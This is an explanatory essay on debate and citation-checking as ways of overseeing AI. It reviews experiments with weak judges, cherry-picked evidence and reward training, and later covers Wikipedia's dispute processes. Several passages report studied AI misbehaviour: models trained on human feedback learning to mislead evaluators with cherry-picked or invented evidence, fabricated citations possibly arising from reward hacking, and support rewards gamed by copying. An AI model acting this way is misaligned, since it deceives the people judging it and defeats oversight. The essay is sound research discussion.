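Debate helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The gains below are in balanced accuracy and come from the researchers' follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the answer for itself.

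| Task | Strong model / judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +13.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
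| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.7 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the successful pairings, the critic might name an input on which the program fails, or a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule, and the judge could check the objection by tracing the example. The two unsuccessful judges tended to summarise what the proposer and the critic had said and then choose between them. They did less checking of their own than when there was no critic.

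Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and if the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that stronger models do everything better.

Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. The successful judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers in debate than in consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right answers they rejected changed little. The gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and a simpler prompt cut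 it by about half for the larger Qwen pairing.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on an earlier design for coding debates, in which two copies of GPT-5 each proposed a solution. Judges accepted 90% of the incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% when they saw no arguments. This failure occurred mostly when both solutions were wrong. The researchers later explained that debaters had no incentive to engage with each other when the judge evaluated each one only on its own answer.

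The follow-up post added mathematics problems and reported that debate helped in five of eight pairings when compared with consultancy. The researchers also tested judges who saw the proposer's answer but no arguments. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Full debate beat the answer-only baseline by 5 to 19 points in four pairings, was within about a point of it in three, and was 5 points worse in one. For example, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics counts as one of the five successes because it scored 0.746 in debate and 0.682 in consultancy. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate had only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

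The post also casts doubt on how much checking the successful judges did. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right, but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably due to harder questions, since those are the ones that critics get wrong. Elasky and colleagues write that much of debate's performance probably comes from the critic's superior ability, and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". The same judge's transcripts on code showed it working through the answer in 98% of its correct verdicts, but a model can write out a derivation and still adopt the critic's answer.

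One commenter objected that the set-up wasn't adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree and had no assigned side. The objection is fair. A judge that rubber-stamps the critic does little harm if the critic is trying to be right and usually is, but a critic that is trying to win can lead such a judge to any conclusion.

Elasky and colleagues scored correctness, and their debaters cited no sources, but the difference between checking and testimony also applies to disputes about citations. "This source is misleading" is testimony, whereas a judge can check "The second paragraph says that the effect appeared only on day wards" in a minute, using a program to confirm that the words are there. A protocol could require every objection to name the words in the claim that overstate the source, or the words in the source that contradict the claim. If one critique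 is as useful as a long exchange, this would also require little work.

### Judges who already trust the answer

Ordinary consultancy is wrong about half of the time by design, whereas people usually consult AI systems that are right much more often. A breakdown that Rahman and colleagues give makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Their judges were right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, but in only 37% of those in which the consultant argued for a falsehood. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant who was right a share q of the time, their accuracy would be

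accuracy = 0.374 + 0.465 × q

Judges' accuracy with a consultant would exceed the 70.1% they reached after debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time, though they would reach 90% by believing everything. Judges at 79% accuracy would still accept 63% of the consultant's falsehoods, compared with about 30% in debate. Average accuracy can therefore favour consultancy even when debate is better at stopping the errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

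Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this more realistic position. They told 192 participants that a model was right most of the time, but not always. Each participant answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants first answered alone, then talked to the model and could change their answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments for both possible answers, much like a single-round debate.

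Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments.

The arguments did weaken people's deference. During the conversation, participants' odds on the model's answer rose by a factor of about 5 if they hadn't read the arguments and about 2.9 if they had. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the effect on overall accuracy was small. An intervention that made people 10 percentage points less likely to follow the model, whether or not it was right, would lower their accuracy by 5 points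 (a loss of 7.5 on the questions the model got right and a gain of 2.5 on those it got wrong).

The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate produced better probabilities than consultancy. Their debaters could reply to each other and to the judge, while Recchia and colleagues' participants read two fixed arguments and then questioned a single model, so the results may not conflict.

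Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in several ways, or both. This was real checking, but it relied on the model being inconsistent, and a more capable model may give a false answer consistently.

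Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people did well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question that its user can.

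In another study, people researched a model's long answers online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but did no better overall than the other group. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

That result is a warning for any protocol that relies on judges looking things up, because a person who half believes an answer can search until something seems to confirm it. Judging a fixed passage leaves less room for this, since the judge doesn't choose the evidence. Confirmation bias could still affect how generously the judge reads. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators were lenient about vague wording even without strong beliefs at stake. An experimenter could measure the bias by giving sceptics and believers the same passages and comparing how often each group accepts claims it agrees with.

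### Getting from support to a winner

All of these experiments scored judges on whether they chose the correct answer, and none scored rulings on whether sources supported claims. Even in the debates with verified quotes, the quotes were only evidence for choosing an answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether judges would make fewer errors if they ruled on support. GopherCite's raters applied both standards, but those judging truth had an answer key, and no opponent argued against the answers.

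Asking debate judges about support also requires a change to the rules, because two opposite answers can both have a source behind them.

| | B's sources support B's answer | B's sources don't support B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A's sources support A's answer** | No winner without a further rule | A wins |
| **A's sources don't support A's answer** | B wins | Neither wins |

The top left cell would probably be common in debates like those on COVID-19. The protocol could settle such cases by ranking the sources, or by requiring each side to show that its view is the prominent one in reliable sources, as Wikipedia's rule on due weight does. The bottom right cell is useful because it lets the judge reject both answers. The judges in the February coding debates mostly failed to do this when both solutions were wrong.

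Rahman and colleagues released their data, which would make a direct comparison fairly easy. A researcher could show the old debates to two new groups of judges, one judging whether claims are true and the other whether the cited sources support them. The researcher would decide in advance how to turn rulings on support into a verdict. Both groups would need the cited pages; otherwise, the group judging support might do better just because it had more to read.

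## Selective evidence and training on the judge's verdict

An advocate can mislead a judge by presenting only the evidence for one side. If that evidence is true and correctly cited from good sources, a judge who checks each claim against its source will find nothing wrong.

### Three studies out of ten

Suppose researchers have run ten equally good trials of air purifiers in classrooms. In three, pupils in rooms with purifiers took fewer sick days, and in the other seven there was no difference. An advocate writes "Air purifiers reduce pupils' sick days" and cites the three. Every citation passes the judge's check, because the articles exist, appeared in respected journals, and report what the advocate says they report.

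To see how badly this can mislead, suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if purifiers work and a 20% chance if they don't. Each favourable trial then multiplies the odds that purifiers work by 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4:

odds from the three cited trials = 4³ = 64 to 1 in favour

odds from all ten trials = 4³ / 4⁷ = 1 to 256, or 256 to 1 against

Both calculations start from even odds. The judge who sees only the advocate's citations becomes almost certain of a claim that the full record makes very unlikely.

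A judge who knew that the advocate had picked the best three of ten trials would be much less convinced. Ten trials almost always include at least three favourable ones if purifiers work, but they also do so 32% of the time if purifiers don't, so the odds should rise only to about 3 to 1. The judge can't make this correction without knowing how many trials there were, and the advocate has no reason to mention it. If there were 100 trials, three favourable ones would be almost no evidence that purifiers work.

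*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a formal model of this tactic, which the American tobacco industry used in the 1950s. Simulated scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers, who start out doubting the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that favour the old treatment. Although nobody falsifies or suppresses results, in many runs the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is worse. Policy makers are less likely to be misled when they listen to more scientists.

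The simulated policy makers treat the propagandist's results like any others, the same mistake as taking the three purifier trials at face value. Real people might be more suspicious, so the model can't show how often the tactic works. It does show that people can reason correctly from every result they receive and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

### Language models and true fragments

Hu, He and colleagues tried something similar on AI systems in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026). They took 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six news events, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each rumour, one AI agent selected true fragments of information, another arranged them into a sequence of posts, and a third checked the posts against the original records. The posts never presented the rumour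 as an established fact. A separate model then read the posts and judged whether they supported the rumour.

Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt.

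Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem, since they were all looking at the same selection. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted, and also when another model reviewed their reports together with the posts.

A check much like the test of support did help. Hu and colleagues' monitor looks for a single post that directly supports the rumour and warns the model if there is none. With the warning, four models were 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate in accepting or rejecting claims. A claim labelled a rumour may still be true, so these figures concern belief without adequate evidence more than belief in falsehoods.

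Judging whether sources support a claim is therefore effective against an advocate who leaves the false conclusion for the judge to infer. The purifier case is harder because three articles state the conclusion outright. Hu and colleagues' monitor would find direct support in each and would not flag the claim.

### What training adds

Unlike verdicts from a one-off check, verdicts used in training influence what the system writes next. Suppose 3% of a model's drafts on some question are false but pass the judge, and the other 97% fail. If the model submits one draft, the judge accepts a falsehood 3% of the time. If the model writes 64 drafts and submits one that passes whenever there is one, the judge accepts a falsehood 1 − 0.97⁶⁴, or about 86%, of the time, even though its error rate on each draft is unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more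 likely, can go further by training the model to write the passing falsehood as its first draft.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the cherry-picking they had warned about. WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question, and the researchers expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. WebGPT could not do this because its browser only let it search and follow links.

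The project used two methods to optimise its answers against the network that predicted people's preferences. The first picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, and people preferred the result to the answer of a model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. People preferred answers from the second, reinforcement learning, 58% of the time in the same comparison, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the preference network was easy to overoptimise, especially by reinforcement learning. With overoptimisation, a model's predicted score can keep rising after people stop liking its answers any better.

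None of these figures measures whether the references were a fair sample of the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but not better than people. So optimising for approval didn't eliminate the benefits of browsing, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

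In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured truth and approval separately. They trained a small model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answers. The reward came from a network that imitated human judgments, some of them collected in Khan and colleagues' work on debate. New evaluators then had access to the story and three minutes to decide whether the model was right.

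With that reward, evaluators approved the model's answers 6.0 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The evaluators' comments suggested that the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent but false arguments, although nobody had asked it to. The evaluators were judging correctness under time pressure. Checking quotations would have caught the invented evidence but not the cherry-picking.

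*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect of training on human feedback. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8% on a benchmark about selling products, but by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two others. Evaluators were more satisfied with the answers after the training.

### Rewards for citation

Developers now also train models directly on whether cited sources support their claims. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one such reward for a system that writes research reports. A program extracts the claims from a report and collects the passages cited for each one. A language model gives a claim 1 point if the passages fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets the point only if it didn't need a citation. The reward also depends on citation precision and on whether the citations point to passages the system retrieved. But it doesn't depend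 on what the report left out, so the three purifier trials would earn full marks.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examines how accuracy changes as the support score rises. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The table gives results for one 9-billion-parameter model on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied from passages | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact match with known answers |
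|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

In every case, the score rose while exact match with known answers fell. The model copied sentences and wrote little else, because a copied sentence is almost certain to have support. When the researchers penalised copying, it declined most questions and filled its answers with sentences so empty that the question alone supported them. Exact match fell partly because a 14-word answer has little room for everything the question asks for, so the shorter answers were less complete but not necessarily more false.

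Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only sentences that the model had worded itself, that added something to the question, and that the passages supported. Across four models and five sets of questions, this cut the share of these self-written sentences that lacked support by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own. Exact-match scores stayed within about a point of the untrained models' scores. A well-designed reward can therefore improve support without this damage, but it didn't make the answers more correct, as measured by exact match.

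Other projects have had mixed results:

- *RSAT* (2026) covers small models that answer questions about tables. With a reward for faithful citation, one model's faithfulness score was 0.977, compared with 0.117 without it, but its accuracy score was slightly lower (0.619 against 0.635).
- In *GRACE* (2026), a reward for correct answers alone made a small model more accurate but less faithful to its documents. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps raised faithfulness and took one accuracy score from 53.5 to 56.0.
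- *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that search agents rewarded for both correct answers and well-cited chains of evidence consistently beat agents rewarded only for correct answers.
- *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that rewards for grounding raised a combined trust score for most models, but one model's answer-correctness score fell from 62.5 to 51.3.

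Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix citations by itself. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined search agents trained only to get verifiable answers right, with no penalty for citing the wrong passage, and found no measurable change in how faithfully they cited.

Support and accuracy can thus rise together, most clearly when the reward includes both. But rewarding correct answers requires an answer key. Without one, training can reward only support, as it did in Pham and colleagues' first experiments. None of these figures shows whether training made the models choose their sources more selectively, which is what worried Nakano and colleagues.

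### Citations that persuade by being there

An advocate hardly needs to select sources if the judge doesn't open them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI systems' answers to their own questions. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a subset of about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a model of people's votes, irrelevant citations were associated with preference for an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways, but two experiments point in the same direction.

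Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to 4,927 Americans. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the results by the same amount whether the links were valid or invalid. In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot questions. Citations taken at random from other people's questions raised trust in the answers, though less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust as much as five. People hovered over the citations to inspect them in under 10% of the answers that had any, and they gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they inspected.

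Experts seem to be more discriminating, though not always. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers comparing answers to scientific questions clearly favoured relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effects were small, at 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points for a typical difference between two answers. Yet in *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations almost decided the votes on literature reviews, and reviews that cited fewer but more important works often lost.

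Model judges react less predictably. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real or invented citations attached. An invented citation on a true claim raised every model's error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, invented citations made three models more accurate and three less accurate. Some of the errors on true claims might be reasonable suspicion, since a judge asked whether a source supports a claim should reject a true claim with an invented source. But real citations also made six of the seven models less accurate on true claims.

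In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), adding a marker of authority to an otherwise identical answer lowered a model judge's score by 0.79 points, while human raters' scores barely changed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that padding answers with real but loosely related references did not lead GPT-4o-mini to favor them. Developers can't assume either that citations will inflate a model judge's scores or that they will have no effect, so they need to test the particular judge they use.

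Training on such preferences could teach a model to supply citations whether or not they exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabrication in models that had gone through later stages such as preference training, but not in most of the base models they came from. Naboulsi also trained a simple network to predict preferences from surface features of the citations. It favoured the later models' output 86% of the time because that output had more citations. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may have caused the fabrication, but that the study doesn't prove it. The later models are also better at following instructions, so they may have invented citations simply because they were asked for them.

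This evidence favours judging answers by whether their sources support them over asking people which answer they prefer. A judge who has to open each source will reject irrelevant and invented ones, but would still accept the three purifier trials.

### An opponent with the other seven studies

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim, but they didn't test it. In the purifier example, how well debate works depends on how much the opponent is allowed to cite.

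| Trials the judge sees | Odds that purifiers work |
|---|---|
| Advocate's three, no opponent | 64 to 1 in favour |
| Advocate's three and three from the opponent | Even |
| Advocate's three and all seven others | 256 to 1 against |

Here, a protocol that gives each side the same number of citations would make a lopsided record look balanced. Weatherall and colleagues found something similar in their model, where journalists who try to report "fairly" on a scientific controversy can have much the same effect as a propagandist. An equal word limit can also hide the imbalance if the opponent describes studies one at a time. The opponent would do better to write "Seven other trials of the same size found no difference" and attach the list for the judge or a checker to go through.

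The opponent also has to find the missing evidence. Hu and colleagues' extra reviewers failed because they added nothing new, and an opponent that reads only the advocate's sources would be in the same position. Training can help, since an opponent that wins by exposing omissions has a reason to search for them. But the opponent will also learn to cite selectively. If most trials had favoured purifiers, it would cite the few that didn't, and the judge would again see real studies on both sides. Rahman and colleagues' judges, who heard both sides on COVID-19, were still wrong about 30% of the time.

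So an opponent can bring out what the advocate hid, but the judge then has to weigh two sets of supported claims.

### Making the body of sources the object of judgment

Wikipedia's rule of due weight is one way to do that. A judge applying it to the purifiers would ask whether the sources taken together support "Air purifiers reduce pupils' sick days", not whether some source does. That claim would fail, but "Three of ten trials found fewer sick days" would pass and still be useful to the reader.

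Much of this can still be done with simple rulings. The organisers could fix the databases, search terms and dates before anyone knows which side the search will help, so that the advocate can no longer choose what the judge sees. A checker would then label every study found as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. For the purifiers, the checker would make ten rulings instead of three, none of them harder than before.

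The difficult part is deciding how much each study should count. Suppose the three favourable trials had 2,000 pupils each and the other seven had 100 each. The favourable trials would then be a minority but include about 90% of the pupils. Two of the seven articles might describe the same trial, or the three large trials might have had no proper comparison group. Settling such questions takes much of the expertise that the test of support was supposed to make unnecessary. The search terms also matter, because a rule that takes whatever a search returns would have given great weight to the believers' view in Dunn's precognition case.

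Due weight therefore brings back some of the hard judgment, though less than ruling on truth would. The judge has to know what the literature contains and which parts deserve respect, but doesn't have to decide whether the literature is right. If most experts are wrong about a question, a judge can apply the rule perfectly and still endorse their wrong answer.

A protocol could spare the judge from weighing the evidence for a general claim by requiring the advocate to cite a published review of it. The judge would then only have to rule on whether the review supports the claim, as with any other source. This seems the most practical version where good reviews exist. It fails where nobody has written one, though the protocol could then limit the advocate to claims about individual studies. It also gives an advocate a reason to look for the most favourable review, as Dunn could have done with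 the meta-analyses on precognition. The organisers would need rules about which reviews to admit, and when several qualify, the judge would have to weigh them against each other.

### Can language models apply neutrality rules?

The nearest test of whether a model could do the weighing is *Seeing Like an AI* (2024). It examined how well language models apply Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which includes due weight. When asked whether an edit was biased, models were right 64% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Some models flagged bias too often and others too rarely, which suggests that they applied different standards of neutrality despite having the same written policy.

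The models did better at rewriting biased passages. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes the editors hadn't, some of them unrelated to neutrality, such as grammar corrections.

Newer models may well do better than these 2024 ones, but the tasks covered only the wording of single edits. A model could learn to delete "brilliant" from a biography without being able to tell that an article on air purifiers omits seven trials. More recently, Vlahos and colleagues had four models rate whole articles on politicians for neutrality, but without an answer key, the ratings don't show whether the models could judge due weight either. Published reviews could supply a key. An experimenter could give a model a summary that cites only some of the studies in a review, withhold the review, and see whether the model notices what is missing.

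What such a model learns would also depend on who grades it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, crowdworkers rated the models' rewrites as more neutral than the editors' rewrites 70% of the time. If a developer used the crowdworkers' ratings as the reward, the model would learn the public's idea of neutrality, which differs from that of the editors who apply the rule.

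## How Wikipedia settles disputes and edit wars

Wikipedia's editors disagree about what neutrality requires, and no chief editor decides who is right. They have built a procedure that starts when one editor undoes another's change and can go as far as an elected committee. An AI protocol that rules on whether sources support claims will need a similar procedure, because two judges will sometimes read the same passage differently and the losing advocate will want a second ruling.

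### From a revert to arbitration

In August 2018, after The New York Times hired the journalist Sarah Jeong for its editorial board, right-wing media presented her old tweets about white people as proof of racism. Nextgov's *Wikipedia, the Last Bastion of Shared Reality* (2018) describes a "brutal edit war" over whether her Wikipedia biography should mention them. Anyone could check that the tweets existed, so verifiability couldn't settle the question. Editors had to decide whether the tweets mattered enough to include, and how to describe them.

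A dispute of this kind can go through six stages, and all but the last deal with content.

| Stage | Who decides | What they could decide about Jeong's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Any editor | Content: which version readers see for now |
| Talk page | The article's editors | Content: a wording they can accept |
| Third opinion | One uninvolved volunteer | Content: advice that nobody has to follow |
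| Request for comment | Anyone who takes part | Content: whether to mention the tweets |
| Closure | One uninvolved editor | Content: what the participants agreed on, if anything |
| Arbitration | An elected committee | Conduct: which editors to restrict or ban |

A revert restores an earlier version of a page, which takes seconds because the software keeps every version. Under the three-revert rule, an editor may not make more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours, even if each concerns a different sentence. Removing obvious vandalism doesn't count. An administrator can block someone who breaks the rule, or who continues an edit war while staying within the limit. The limit applies to each person, so five editors who agree can make 15 reverts in a day while a lone opponent can make three.

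Administrators can also protect a page. Semi-protection stops unregistered users and very new accounts from editing it, and full protection stops everyone except administrators. Full protection usually freezes the current version, whatever it is, so it stops the edit war without deciding who was right.

Editors are then supposed to talk. The third-opinion service is only for disputes between two people. Editors can also ask a volunteer to mediate, but *I Beg to Differ* (2021) notes that they must first show that they have recently discussed the matter at length on the talk page.

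If that fails, any editor can open a request for comment by writing a neutral question. A bot lists the request and invites a random selection of volunteers, and the discussion stays open for 30 days by default. An uninvolved editor may then close it. Wikipedia's page on closing discussions suggests waiting until the same people are repeating themselves and few new ones are joining. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, a closure usually states whether there is consensus for the proposal, against it or neither, and briefly explains why.

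Other editors can undo a bad closure. *Requests for comment/Archive 16* (2018), from Wikipedia's requests for comment talk page, describes a case from June 2018 in which an unregistered user closed a discussion about the flag of Syria that had run for more than a month. Another editor reversed the closure because unregistered users may not close formal discussions.

Administrators and the Arbitration Committee deal mainly with behavior. The committee could ban someone from editing Jeong's biography, but it wouldn't normally decide whether the tweets belong there. Editors can also impose bans. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that they banned Sanger indefinitely for urging his followers outside Wikipedia to influence its content. Sanger says the ban proves that Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity.

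Decisions about conduct can affect content, although the table separates the two. If most of the people banned from a subject are on one side, the other side will find it easier to win the next argument about content.

### Measuring edit wars

Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars, because editors revert vandalism all the time. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, counted mutual reverts instead, meaning cases in which two editors have each reverted the other on the same article. Their controversy score is

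M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

E is the number of editors on the article who have taken part in mutual reverts. For each mutual revert, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits the reverted editor and the reverting editor have made to the article. The sum uses the smaller number, so a fight between two veterans counts for much more than one between a veteran and a vandal. The sum also leaves out the most active pair, so that a feud between just two people doesn't make an article look controversial.

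For example, suppose editors A, B, C and D have made 400, 300, 250 and 120 edits to an article. A has exchanged reverts with B and C, and B has exchanged reverts with D. The smaller edit count in each pair is 300 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 120 for B and D. Without the top pair, A and B, the sum is 370, so M = 4 × 370 = 1,480.

Yasseri and colleagues compared samples of articles at different scores with human judgments, then treated any article scoring above 1,000 as controversial. In January 2010, about 12,000 of the English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles (0.4%) passed that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

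The controversial articles followed three patterns:

- In the first, the score rises quickly and then levels off as editors reach consensus. The article on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten did this.
- In the second, war and peace alternate, as in the article on Iran. In a sample of 44 articles on subjects that outside events rarely affect, successive wars were about 1,300 edits apart on average.
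- In the third, the fighting never stops. The articles on anarchism and Barack Obama were examples.

In many articles, the five most combative pairs accounted for more than half of the score. Blocking a few people could therefore end many edit wars, but not the third kind, where new editors kept replacing those who had left.

Yasseri and colleagues also read talk pages and came away with the impression that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit." They thought debates usually ended because someone intervened, people became exhausted or one group clearly outnumbered the other. This was a qualitative judgment, but their figures also give little sign that discussion calmed disputes. On the English Wikipedia, talk page length had a positive correlation of 0.54 with controversy score.

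The score agrees fairly well with human judgment. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent study that found it among the most reliable measures for very controversial articles. But the score misses some conflict because, as *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) points out, editors can fight about policy or argue on a talk page without reverting anything.

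The subjects that cause disputes are also hard to predict. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) covers about 4.7 million reverts in 13 languages during Wikipedia's first ten years. Editors fought over religion and politics in almost every language, but Spanish-language editors also fought over football, and Czech-language editors over sex.

A more recent study, *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, The Encyclopedia Herald of Ukraine, 2026), compared 40 English articles on calm subjects with 40 on politically or culturally controversial ones, using material from January 2021 to March 2025. The calm articles had significantly fewer reverts and less conflict, as expected from how they were chosen. The more informative finding is that editors of the controversial articles argued about sources and accused each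 other of ideological bias more often, and a small group was more likely to dominate the discussion. So a rule that everyone must cite sources doesn't end arguments on such subjects. Twenty Arabic articles had fewer reverts and less debate than the English ones, but they also had less editing.

### Requests that nobody closes

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when editors ask the wider community for help. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, gives a detailed account of the work, which covers 7,316 requests for comment made between 2011 and 2017. The researchers could classify the outcomes of 7,087:

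| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it formally | 4,086 | 57.7% |
| Someone ended it informally | 672 | 9.5% |
| It went stale | 2,329 | 32.9% |

An informal ending can be adequate, for example when everyone agrees or the person who asked withdraws the question. Stale requests are failures, because some editors wait for a ruling before they continue working on the article. Even formally closed requests took 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting after the last comment.

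The researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and read 40 unclosed requests. In 22 of the 40, participants had commented on what was wrong. In 14 of these, the person who opened the request had caused the problem, for example by asking a vague or slanted question. Four had descended into bickering, and in another four the answer was too obvious to need a closure. The closers gave other reasons for leaving requests unclosed. Some requests were too technical or too long, and others seemed too trivial to be worth the time. Closing a bitter dispute could also hurt the closer later. One closer who had ruled on a fight between two large factions later applied for a role on the site, and people held the ruling against them.

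Few people do this work. Only 759 accounts had closed any requests, and more than half of those had closed just one, while the busiest had closed 352. In MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Zhang says closers are in short supply, especially for longer and more consequential discussions.

Requests were more likely to be closed if they had more experienced participants and less likely if they had more comments. But these features predict the outcome only modestly. The best model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always guessing that a request would be closed. According to the abstract that accompanies the dataset, Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, the model came close to this accuracy one week after a request opened.

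A closure isn't always final. Editors keep a list of challenged closures, which included 80 from these years. Of those, 40% stood and 25% ended with a withdrawal, a reversal or a reopened discussion. These cases were unusually contentious, so they can't be used to estimate how often closers get things wrong in general.

The figures may also be out of date, though the process is still in regular use. According to Wikipedia's requests for comment FAQ, editors started about two requests a day as of 2024, down from three before 2021.

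### Slant, revisions and politically mixed editors

Settling a dispute is of little use if the resulting article is badly biased. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared Wikipedia's articles on US politics with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s articles on the same subjects. It measured each article's slant using phrases that members of Congress from one party used more than those from the other. Slant is negative if the phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican, and bias is the slant's distance from zero. Two articles with slants of −0.3 and +0.3 therefore have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3.

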